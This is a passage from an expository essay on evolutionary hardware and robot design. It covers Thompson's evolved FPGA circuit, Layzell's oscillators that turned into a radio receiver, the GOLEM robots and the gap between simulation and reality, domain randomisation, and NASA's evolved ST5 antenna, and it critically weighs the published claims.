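During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In each case the output for one of the two tones flickered to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time, because the frequency at which the output changes over had shifted. The circuit's only time reference is the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. At the normal temperature the output was steady for any frequency above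 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, which gave the circuit some margin for such shifts.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip, where the delays and capacitances would be slightly different. The best individual's fitness fell by about 7%. But the population still varied after thousands of generations, and another member was within 0.1% of perfect in the new region. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours of testing, performance was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the best individual again got worse, but another worked perfectly.

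The 1996 paper does not report a test on a second chip. In a later test, the circuit performed worse on another chip of the same type than on the one where it evolved, so the retelling has some basis.

### What engineers give up, and what they get for it

Thompson used the circuit to argue that engineers rely on separate parts with restricted interactions, at higher and higher levels, because nobody can consider every interaction in a design at once. To design this circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, and would have to consider them all at every stage. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) lists the global clock as another restriction that makes hardware easy to analyse.

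The logic gate illustrates what such a restriction excludes. A gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification, so its output normally moves quickly to fully high or fully low. A digital designer waits for it to get there, usually until the next tick of a clock, and then treats it as a 0 or a 1. The designer ignores what the voltage does on the way, though it might be useful. An evolutionary algorithm that scores only the measured output doesn't rely on a model of the circuit, so it can do without the restriction. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize that conventional methods work in constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and leave most of it unexplored.

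Thompson, Harvey and Husbands describe an earlier case, a robot controller made of a few bits of memory and a handful of simple storage elements. It took echo pulses directly from two sonars and drove two motors with no other processing, and the robot avoided walls in the real world. A human designer would normally have used a clock to time such a circuit, but here the search could produce circuits with or without one.

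Both circuits show that a search can find working designs outside the usual rules, but they are weaker evidence that such designs are better. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the tone circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he added that a genius designer might prove him wrong. He had also forbidden the clock and the filter that make the task easy, so he was comparing the circuit with what an engineer could build without them.

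The argument also leaves out that the restrictions make a circuit portable as well as understandable. If a design relies only on each gate reaching 0 or 1 before the next clock tick, small differences in capacitance between two chips do not affect it. They do affect a circuit that uses the voltages in between. Thompson called this the outstanding problem with unrestricted evolution.

### A radio, a soldering iron and an oscilloscope

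The circuits in these experiments were tested on real hardware, so none could gain from an error in simulated physics the way Sims's twitching swimmers did. Evolution on hardware can still go wrong in other ways, as Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's work shows.

Layzell, then also at Sussex, found FPGAs awkward for research because the manufacturer decides what the cells are and test equipment can reach only a small part of the chip. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) he presented a board on which programmable switches connect whatever components the researcher plugs in. He used it to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave on its own, from ten transistors. He supplied no capacitors, which would normally set the timing.

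Random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, and added a bonus for being close to 25 kHz and holding a constant frequency. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from the laboratory's computers, which were stable enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the extremely high input resistance that this kind of receiver needs. The output voltage rose when somebody's hand came near the board.

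The fault was in the misspecified fitness function, which rewarded amplitude whatever its source. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) instead tells this as a story about a circuit that cheated, and quotes Layzell's reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor". The radio was one of the failures in an experiment that produced a working oscillator half the time.

The successful circuits also depended on their particular parts and surroundings. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. If Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order, presumably because that order left some charge in the right place. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to ground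 and worked only while it was plugged in, so they would always have worked when someone checked them with it.

Bird and Layzell think this sensitivity could be useful. In a simulation, the programmer decides in advance which features of the world can affect a sensor, so the search can never discover a new kind of sensing. Nobody had planned for radio waves on the motherboard, but the search produced a radio receiver. The only earlier example they know of is a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate. Pask rewarded useful growth with more current, and in about half a day he trained the device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. A robot designer would still want to choose which of these sensitivities to keep, but the radio was noticed only because somebody investigated a suspicious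 signal.

### Newer chips

Work of this kind on FPGAs largely stopped after Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Manufacturers keep the meaning of the configuration bits secret on most later chips, so researchers cannot evolve those bits directly. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) resumed this work on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap chip whose configuration format other people had already worked out.

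They first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model. It ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so nominally identical chips still differ. Then they evolved a slower oscillator, repeating one of Thompson's early experiments. The score counted pulses over one second and compared the count with a target. The best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and over time its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. The score had asked for the right number of pulses and not for even spacing. (Whitley and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations.)

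This circuit was far more fragile than Thompson's. On two other chips it produced no output at all, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. When the team heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to zero, but it recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration to 7 °C, the chip gave no proper output until it had warmed up for several minutes. These results confirm that evolved circuits depend on their conditions, but they do not repeat Thompson's main experiment, because in 2021 the team was still working on the tone discriminator.

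### Evolving on several chips at once

The calculation used earlier for simulator errors applies here with one change. Let a design's merit be its average performance over all the chips and rooms in which somebody might use it. Its score on one chip in one room is then

score = merit + fit to those conditions

If the two terms are independent and vary equally, the fit to the conditions makes up half of the winner's lead, just as simulator error did. Averaging every design's score over ten chips cuts the variance of the second term to a tenth, and its share of the winner's lead from a half to one eleventh, about 9%. But averaging reduces only the effects that differ from chip to chip. If all ten chips share an oscilloscope, or are in a room with the same radio signals, a design can depend on those as much as before.

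Thompson had proposed something like this in 1996, with every circuit tested on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run on a range of supply voltages. Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus he later built, which he called the Evolvatron. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) reports that he evolved the final population of the tone experiment further on five chips, which he kept at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuits to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. That is encouraging, but it comes from only five cases and one easy task.

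A circuit's dependence on one particular chip matters less if the search is run separately on every chip. Whitley and colleagues cite Takahashi and colleagues, who used an evolutionary algorithm to correct clock timing in individual chips after manufacture. Each unit then needs its own tuning and tests. Most designers of evolved circuits instead score their designs in simulation, because they want a design that anybody can manufacture and reproduce.

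Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, repeated the tone experiment under varied conditions and supplied an optional 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolved circuit used. In a digital simulator, which treats every gate as a perfect 0 or 1, the design behaved exactly as it did on the chip, although nothing in the set-up had required digital behaviour. The experiment changed the conditions and the clock together, so it can't show which mattered more. It does suggest that a search for a portable circuit may arrive at some of the design conventions that Thompson had set out to drop. The resemblance to human design was only partial, because the simulated circuit produced many brief stray pulses that conventional digital methods would have avoided.

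## The GOLEM robots and the gap between simulation and reality

Thompson could test a new circuit every few seconds because software rewired the chip. A new robot body takes hours to make, so Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, at Brandeis University, evolved theirs in a simulator and built only a few of the winners. They described the program, called GOLEM for Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics, in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). As far as they knew, they were the first to connect artificial evolution to an automatic construction method. They measured how far three of the machines crawled. One matched its simulated distance almost exactly, and the other two covered less than 40% of theirs.

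### Bars, actuators and artificial neurons

A GOLEM robot consists of straight bars that meet at ball joints. The frame may be rigid or may bend and fold, depending on how the bars connect. The controller is a network of artificial neurons, each with a threshold and weighted connections to the others. A neuron can also connect to a bar, which turns the bar into a linear actuator that can lengthen or shorten. The robots have no sensors, so their controllers are open-loop.

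Lipson and Pollack chose such elementary parts deliberately. Ready-made modules speed up a search, but they rule out many designs and build in their makers' assumptions. GOLEM's genotype is a direct encoding that lists every joint, bar, neuron and actuator.

The search started with 200 empty machines, with no bars or neurons. The program repeatedly picked a parent, favouring fitter ones, and replaced a randomly chosen machine with a mutated copy of that parent. A mutation could change the length of a bar or the weight of a connection, add or remove a small part, split a bar in two, or attach a neuron to a bar. Fitness was the straight-line distance that the centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of the neural network. Several tens of generations usually passed before anything moved, because movement requires a neural network whose changing output is connected to a bar. A run lasted 300 to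 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations.

The successful machines typically had around 20 parts. Some were symmetrical, although nothing in the program specified symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical machines move in straighter lines and so end up farther from where they started. They also noticed that running the program on 16 processors at once favored simple machines, even though the fitness function did not include simplicity. Simple machines finished their trials sooner, so they reproduced more often.

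### A simulator without momentum

GOLEM's simulator was quasi-static: it treated movement as a series of poses in which the robot could stand still. The actuators changed length by at most a centimetre per cycle. To find the pose in which the robot would then settle, the program minimised the sum of three energies: the elastic energy of the bars, their gravitational energy, and a penalty for parts that overlapped each other or the floor. It also modelled static friction, which resists the start of sliding. Random noise kept robots from balancing in unstable poses.

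This method ignores momentum, so it cannot simulate a jump. But it also prevented GOLEM's robots from gaining free energy by twitching, as Sims's swimmers had. Lipson and Pollack also expected slow movement to transfer more reliably to real machines.

The evolved bodies were only points and lines, so another program expanded them into solid parts with joints and motor mounts that people had designed. A commercial 3D printer made each body in one piece, with every ball already inside its socket and thin plastic supports that broke when the robot first moved. Printing the three robots took 22, 12 and 18 hours. People snapped in standard stepper motors, and a microcontroller ran the evolved network.

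Lipson and Pollack say that, apart from inserting the motors, people only had to tell the simulator what kinds of things could be manufactured. That involved a lot of information, including the choice of parts, the stiffness of the plastic and the model of friction.

### Three machines on a real floor

| Machine | How it moves | Simulated distance (cm) | Built robot, corrected for size (cm) | Built robot, as measured (cm) | Corrected distance as share of simulated |
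|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | Pushes its central bar against the floor | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 | 100% |
| Arrow | Two side limbs push while the centre retracts, then the reverse | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 | 38% |
| Pusher | Pushes an actuator down onto the floor from a raised body | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 | 27% |

The built robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so Lipson and Pollack scaled up the distances measured on the built robots before comparing them with the simulated distances. The figures imply that the pusher, for example, was built at about 64% of its simulated size.

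Lipson and Pollack write that the machines faithfully reproduced the behaviour of their simulated ancestors. This fairly describes how they moved, since each robot used the same mechanism as in the simulator. But the limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped on the floor, and Lipson and Pollack concluded that their friction model was unrealistic.

The slipping also changed the ranking. In simulation the pusher went more than twice as far as the tetrahedron, but on the real floor the tetrahedron went much farther. A team that printed only the top scorer in simulation would have missed the best of the three machines. The shortfall grew with the simulated score, as expected from the earlier calculation about selection and error, though three robots are too few to establish a pattern.

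### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, divide the reality gap in two. They reserve that name for the difference between the simulated world and the real one, and call the resulting difference in performance the performance gap:

performance gap = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the average score of a given controller in each world. GOLEM shows why the distinction is useful. All three machines came from the same simulator, with the same faulty friction, but the performance gap was 0.1 centimetres for the tetrahedron and 61.7 for the pusher.

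Some of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong parameters, when the simulator uses the right equation with the wrong number. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure exactly, and they can change as a robot wears. In the simplest model of friction, a foot slips if it pushes sideways with more than μ times its load, the force pressing it down. Suppose μ is 0.8 in the simulator but 0.4 on the real floor. A foot that pushes sideways with 0.3 times its load grips in both, while one that pushes with 0.6 times its load grips only in the simulator. Something like this may explain why the tetrahedron performed as well in reality as in simulation.

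Other differences come from missing physics, which adjusting the simulator's parameters cannot correct. Aljalbout and colleagues list many examples, including links that bend, gears with play in them, and motors that respond late. Simulators also rarely model the battery, whose voltage can drop when several joints accelerate at once, reducing the torque of every motor. Simplified contact models and finite time steps add further errors.

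Selection favours designs that benefit from either kind of simulator error, so a simulator accurate enough to check one human design may be too inaccurate to choose among 100,000 evolved ones.

One response is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers measure the real robot and adjust the simulator's parameters to match. They can also train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements, then use it to correct some of the simulator's errors. Both methods work best when the robot already exists. A team still searching for a body can measure its motors and floor in advance, but it cannot yet record how the finished robot moves.

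The other response is to accept that the simulator is wrong and look for designs that work anyway.

### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random noise a simulator should contain. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, and evolved only its controller. They based their simulator on measurements of the real robot's sensors and wheels, including how much the readings varied. They evolved controllers in simulation with no noise, the measured amount, and twice that amount, then ran them on the real Khepera. The two tasks were avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. The team did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all, and judged by eye how well the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour.

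| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles (out of 10) | Average match, approaching a lamp (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Matched noise gave the best average on both tasks. But the scores are subjective, and with five runs per combination, the individual results overlap. The failures are more informative, because Jakobi and colleagues could explain them.

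In a simulation without noise, one robot circled the arena indefinitely by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which was possible because it always reacted identically to the same situation. The real Khepera never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route, and it hit things because its controller ignored the sensors on one side.

One controller evolved with double noise found the lamp well in simulation but was useless on the real robot, which jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The controller used a light sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings fell just short of the level needed to drive it forward. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over that level. The controller had evolved to rely on this noise, but the real sensors produced too little of it.

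### Making unreliable features useless

The light-seeker could depend on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed changing the simulator between trials as well. Jakobi noted that no simulator can include everything or model anything with complete accuracy. But a controller needs only some features of the world to do its task, so the simulator has to be roughly right only about those.

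Jakobi called the chosen features the base set. Everything else in the simulator is arbitrary, and the program varies it so widely from trial to trial that a controller that relies on it will sometimes fail. The program also varies the base set, but only slightly, so that successful controllers can tolerate modest errors in it. Each controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, which favours controllers that succeed every time.

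Jakobi tested this with a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward the same side at the junction. His simulator took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. The simulated robot drove down one corridor, vanished, and reappeared in the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. A real maze would have an opening behind the robot, but the simulator had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall meaningless by setting them high in some trials, low in some and random in others. He also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres, along with their length, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. The small changes to the base set altered the wheel speeds and the response of the infrared sensors.

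A run took about four hours on a workstation, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi tested one evolved controller in 60 consecutive trials on the real Khepera, and it turned the correct way in all of them. A third of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator. He obtained similarly robust results with a second robot, which had to use a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steer toward the triangle.

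This is much stronger evidence than the earlier scores, though it still concerns controllers for bodies that people had designed. The method also depends on people knowing in advance which features matter. If the base set leaves out something the task needs, or if the variation is too great, no reliable controller will evolve. Jakobi recognised another drawback: the search can no longer exploit a useful effect nobody thought of, as it did in Thompson's circuit. Choosing a base set is probably harder when the body can change too, because people cannot list in advance all the ways an unknown body might touch the ground.

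### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Jakobi's simulators needed no real trials during the search. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux instead used a few real trials to learn which designs the simulator could predict, a method they call the transferability approach. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes its aim as making the search account for the simulator's limits.

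The program runs a few candidates on the real robot and records how far each result differs from the simulation. It uses these results to train a model that predicts the disagreement for untested candidates from a short description of their behaviour. The search then has two objectives, a high simulated score and a low predicted disagreement. Low disagreement alone is not enough, because a robot that stands still behaves the same in simulation and in reality.

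In an invented example, a robot has six crawling gaits, A to F. A model describes each gait by a single number, the grip it needs, which is the sideways push of a foot divided by the load on it. The team has tested gaits A, C and F on the real robot. For the others, the model estimates the disagreement between simulation and reality by drawing straight lines between the tested gaits.

| Gait | Grip needed | Simulated distance (cm) | Real distance (cm) | Disagreement (cm) | Simulated distance minus disagreement (cm) |
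|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 38 |
| B | 0.3 | 58 | not tested | 6 (predicted) | 52 |
| C | 0.4 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| D | 0.5 | 55 | not tested | 23 (predicted) | 32 |
| E | 0.6 | 75 | not tested | 36 (predicted) | 39 |
| F | 0.8 | 90 | 28 | 62 | 28 |

A search based only on simulated distance would choose F, which is the worst of the three gaits tested on the real floor. With two objectives, the program can discard D, because B goes farther in simulation and has a smaller predicted disagreement. The other five each offer a different compromise between the two. If every disagreement is a loss of distance, B should go farthest on the real floor, at about 52 centimetres, although nobody has run it on the robot. The team would test B next and add the result to the model.

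The model can be wrong too, and the search will favour designs for which the model underestimates the disagreement between simulation and reality. The description the model uses must also include whatever causes that disagreement. If feet slipped because of their shape, a model given only the grip needed would not predict the slipping.

Each real trial of a gait takes about a minute on the same robot, but each trial of a body requires building another machine. Bodies may also be harder to predict. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPID* that the gap is often non-monotonic with respect to morphology, meaning that it does not simply grow or shrink as a body changes in one direction. A body halfway between two that transfer well might transfer badly, and interpolating linearly between tested bodies would not reveal this.

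### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies Jakobi's idea of varying the simulator to much larger simulations. At the start of each trial, the program draws new values for friction, mass, motor delay and other quantities from ranges that people have set. If ξ stands for all these values, the search looks for the body ω and controller π that maximise

average over ξ of R(π, ω, ξ)

where R is the score in one trial. Most projects fix ω and train only π.

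To see the effect on the six gaits, suppose that μ is equally likely to take any value between 0.3 and 0.9, and that a gait covers 20 centimetres whenever its feet slip. F needs a μ of at least 0.8, so it slips in five trials out of six and averages about 32 centimetres. C slips in one trial out of six and averages about 53. B never slips and has the highest average, 58, so it can be chosen without any real trials.

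The result depends on the ranges. If the team had drawn μ from between 0.8 and 1.0, F would never have slipped in simulation and would have won, but it would have failed on the real floor. Very wide ranges favour slow, cautious designs or prevent any design from succeeding reliably. Some teams now automate the choice of ranges. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a paper on quadruped design, cites a system called DrEureka that proposes both the reward formula and the randomisation.

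Randomisation also helps less when the simulator leaves out some of the physics. If the simulated legs are always rigid, varying the friction does not prepare a controller for legs that bend. Nor does randomisation remove an error that is present in every trial. Even if Sims had varied the drag of the water, Euler's method would still have given his twitching swimmers free energy.

Domain randomisation has been very successful for controllers. A closed-loop controller can detect a slip and adjust, so it isn't limited to one cautious gait. Aljalbout and colleagues count domain randomisation among the main techniques behind recent transfers from simulation to real robots, including quadrupeds that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races. A body can't adapt during a trial, so the search has to find one shape that works across the whole range of simulated conditions.

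### Evolution on real robots

Scoring every design on a real robot avoids the simulator's errors, but it is slow. Jakobi cites a 1994 experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada used a real Khepera to evolve a controller that moved the robot around without collisions. Each of the 100 generations took 39 minutes, for a total of 65 hours. Somebody also has to supply power, return the robot to its starting position and repair it when it breaks, or else build equipment that does these things. A design that evolves on one piece of hardware may also come to depend on it, as Thompson's circuit did.

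A compromise is to start evolution in simulation and finish it on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and others evolved Khepera controllers in simulation. The controllers worked poorly when transferred to the real robot, but after a few more generations there, they worked well.

Bodies take far longer to test. GOLEM's three robots took about 17 hours each to print, on average. At that rate, one printer would need almost 200 years to make all 100,000 candidates in a single run. In Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that only a handful of physical robots had evolved bodies. As far as he knew, all of them had evolved in simulation, and only the final designs had been built.

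As a remedy, Winfield proposed an automated factory for evolution. He took part in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which produced the work by Li and colleagues. The project has developed the main parts of such a factory: a 3D printer for the skeletons and a machine that attaches the ready-made components. Building every body in a run would still take months, and Li and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation.

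Another way to reduce the building work is to make one robot that can take many shapes. Tønnes Nygaard's quadruped can change the length of its own legs, so researchers can test a new body without printing new parts. But the choice of bodies is much smaller, since the robot always has four legs of the same basic design.

Quick-release parts are an intermediate option. RAPID, a robot gripper, has fingers and sensors that people can swap without tools. Yin and colleagues, who developed it, estimate that changing configurations takes about 5 seconds instead of 8 minutes. RAPID is not an evolutionary system, and a person still makes each change, but a search over ready-made parts could use the same kind of joint.

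### Whole bodies in 2025 and 2026

Controllers now routinely transfer from simulation to real robots, but Yin and colleagues say that co-design research still takes place almost exclusively in simulation because repeated changes to real hardware cost too much. They add that manual assembly remains the bottleneck for physical evolution. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), which presents a method for generating bodies and controllers together, reports results only from the MuJoCo simulator. According to its limitations section, testing varied bodies would require manufacturing them or using reconfigurable hardware, while most available robots are humanoids or quadrupeds with fixed shapes.

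*Co-Design Gym* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, describes advanced hardware prototyping as now affordable enough that co-design no longer has to stay in simulation, though it still lists transfer to reality as a challenge. It also finds that other co-design test suites tend to cover a narrow set of tasks or lack realistic environments, so a high score on one of them is poor evidence of how a built robot will perform.

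A few projects have gone further, including the modular legged robots that ran outdoors and BRIDGE, an open-source humanoid. To its developers' knowledge, BRIDGE is the first humanoid co-design project to show results in both physical hardware and control (*BRIDGE*, 2026). They criticise most earlier work for ignoring the motors and whether anyone could manufacture the robot. Designing a humanoid is a much narrower problem than designing GOLEM's arbitrary frames of bars, because people have already settled the humanoid's general form.

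## The evolved antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites

A simulator can predict an antenna's performance far more reliably than a GOLEM robot's crawl, because an antenna has no feet that slip or joints that bend. A team led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center took advantage of this when it evolved a radio antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites that NASA launched on 22 March 2006. The antenna is a short wire with several bends, which SpaceNews compared to a bent paperclip. It has no controller, so the search only had to find a shape. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

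### What the antenna had to do

Each satellite was about half a metre across, weighed about 25 kilograms with fuel, and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. The original plan put the satellites in a long elliptical orbit about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth, where they would communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground.

The main requirement concerned gain, which is how strongly an antenna transmits in a given direction compared with an imaginary antenna that transmits equally in all directions. Engineers measure gain in decibels, where 0 means equal strength, +3 about double, and −5 about a third. The unit used here is dBic, where the "c" stands for circular polarisation, meaning that the wave's electric field rotates as it travels. The gain had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40° and 80° from the direction pointing straight out of the satellite's face,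 all the way round. An antenna can send more power in some directions only by sending less in others.

The antenna also had to match its cable. When the match is poor, some of the power reflects back into the cable and sets up a standing wave. Engineers describe this by the ratio of the highest to the lowest voltage along the cable, which is 1 for a perfect match. The limit was 1.2 at the transmit frequency of 8,470 MHz and 1.5 at the receive frequency of about 7,209 MHz. At a ratio of 1.2, less than 1% of the power is reflected, and at 1.5, 4% is. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres tall and wide.

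### Forward and rotate

The team decided in advance that the antenna would be a monopole, a wire that rises from a metal surface, with four identical arms at right angles to one another. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) attributes this choice to past experience with wire antennas. Because the arms were identical, the search had to design only one, and the program made three rotated copies.

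The genotype was a small program for drawing an arm, similar to the programs that move a turtle across the screen in the children's programming language LOGO. The "forward" command adds a straight wire of a given length and moves the drawing point to its end. Three "rotate" commands turn the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. Every arm starts from a vertical feed wire 0.4 centimetres long. If the next two commands rotate the direction 60° from vertical and add 1 centimetre of wire, the new wire ends 0.9 centimetres above the base and 0.87 centimetres out from the axis. The commands form a tree, and the wire branches wherever the tree does.

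The best program of this kind produced an antenna called ST5-3-10, whose arms each had one branch. The program was much longer than necessary. It sometimes used up to a dozen rotations in a row to set the angle between two wires, although two are enough. A program's length did not affect its score, so the search did not favor shorter programs.

Lohn and colleagues ran a second algorithm that did not allow branches. Its genotype listed the coordinates of each bend, which came to 12 numbers for an arm with four segments.

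### A score with three factors

For the branching antennas, the fitness function multiplied three numbers, and the search tried to make the product as small as possible:

F = V × G × O

V measures the match and is the product of the two adjusted standing-wave ratios. A ratio above 1.15 for transmitting or 1.25 for receiving is increased by twice the excess. Any ratio below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so a better match than the mission needs earns no reward.

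G measures weak gain. The program checked the gain in 792 directions, spaced every 5° from 40° to 90° and all the way round. G is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic across those directions. O is 1 plus 0.1 for each direction in which the gain is below 0.01 dBic.

Suppose an antenna has a ratio of 1.3 for receiving and 1.1 for transmitting, and its gain is −0.5 dBic in 20 directions and comfortably high in the others. The receiving ratio becomes 1.4, so V is 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54. G is 1 + 0.1 × 20 × 1 = 3 and O is also 3, so F is 1.54 × 3 × 3, or about 13.9. A perfect match would lower F only to 10.9, while fixing the 20 weak directions would lower it to 1.54. The lowest possible score is 1.21.

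Two features of this procedure guarded against differences between simulation and reality. The mission required 0 dBic, but the score was set to target 0.5 dBic, to leave room for errors in the simulator. The program also tested each antenna several times with small random changes to the angles of its joints and the thickness of its wire, to imitate imprecise manufacturing, and kept the worst score. This is stricter than the domain randomisation described earlier, which averages the scores. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

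### A new orbit

SpaceNews reports that the initial design took about 10 hours of computing. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested ST5-3-10 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues say the antenna met all the requirements, although its measured standing-wave ratio was slightly above the limit. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would correct the ratio.

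While the antenna was going through the tests required for flight, NASA changed the launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005). The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40°, a region the first score had not covered.

No four-arm antenna of the original type could provide this. A wire does not radiate along its own length, so the vertical parts of the arms send nothing straight out, and the radiation from the horizontal parts of opposite arms cancels in that direction. The gap in coverage came from the symmetry that people had imposed, so the team had to change the kind of antenna as well as the score.

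| | First design (ST5-3-10) | Design that flew (ST5-33-142-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain, 40° to 80° | At least 0 dBic | At least 0 dBic |
| Required gain, 0° to 40° | None | At least −5 dBic |
| Arms | Four identical arms | One |
| Branches | Allowed | Banned |
| Third factor in the score | Number of directions with weak gain | Unevenness of the gain around the axis |

The team banned branches because it had found branching antennas hard to build accurately enough. It replaced the third factor because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall with every turn. The new score also gave each angle its own target and weight. In the transmit band, for example, a shortfall at 70° counted ten times as much as one at 20°.

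Within a month of the change, the team had evolved, built and tested two new antennas, and NASA approved one of them for flight. Chamber tests at Goddard confirmed that ST5-33-142-7 met the revised requirements. Linden and colleagues report that the spacecraft operated successfully throughout the mission.

The speed of the redesign is perhaps the best practical argument for the method, since the team could keep most of its software and change the arms and the score. But people recognised that the symmetry had to be dropped. They also specified the feed wire, the single wire thickness used in each run and every weight in the formula, and they banned branches. Within those limits, the search found a shape that Lohn and colleagues think an expert would probably not have drawn.

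### The comparison with the contractor's antenna

NASA had already hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antennas by conventional methods. The laboratory produced a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn, Hornby and Linden worked in parallel with this group, and in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (2008) they call that fortunate because engineers seldom get such a direct comparison.

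Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices achieved 38% efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. Unlike the helix, the evolved antenna needed no phasing circuit, so it had fewer parts to build. The team estimated that designing and making the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with five for the helix.

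These figures probably make the evolved antenna look better than the evidence allows. The helix is a single design by one contractor, who was aiming at a different target. NASA had also issued a "desired" pattern, with gain rising from 0 dBic at 40° to 4 dBic at 90°, and the mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to that pattern. Lohn and colleagues reported this in 2003. But when Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the antenna in a competition for human-competitive results, they wrote that it had met the requirements and the contractor's had not, though they also included an abstract describing the two as "comparable in performance". *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) states that both of the first evolved antennas "outperformed" the helix.

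The results also come from different evolved antennas. The estimate of three person-months was for ST5-3-10, which never flew. The published mock-up measurements show a helix paired with ST5-104.33, and the evolved antenna that flew was ST5-33-142-7. According to a bibliographer's note on Hornby and colleagues' paper, NASA flew both evolved and helical antennas, and SpaceNews describes one computer-designed antenna on each satellite. Each satellite therefore seems to have carried one of each type, the combination that scored 80% on the mock-up, rather than the two evolved antennas that scored 93%.

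The project also does not show that evolution was the best way to search. A simpler search with the same simulator might have done as well. Lohn and colleagues wanted an antenna that met the requirements, so they did not compare their algorithms with each other or with any other method, or repeat runs to collect statistics.

### Why the simulator could be trusted

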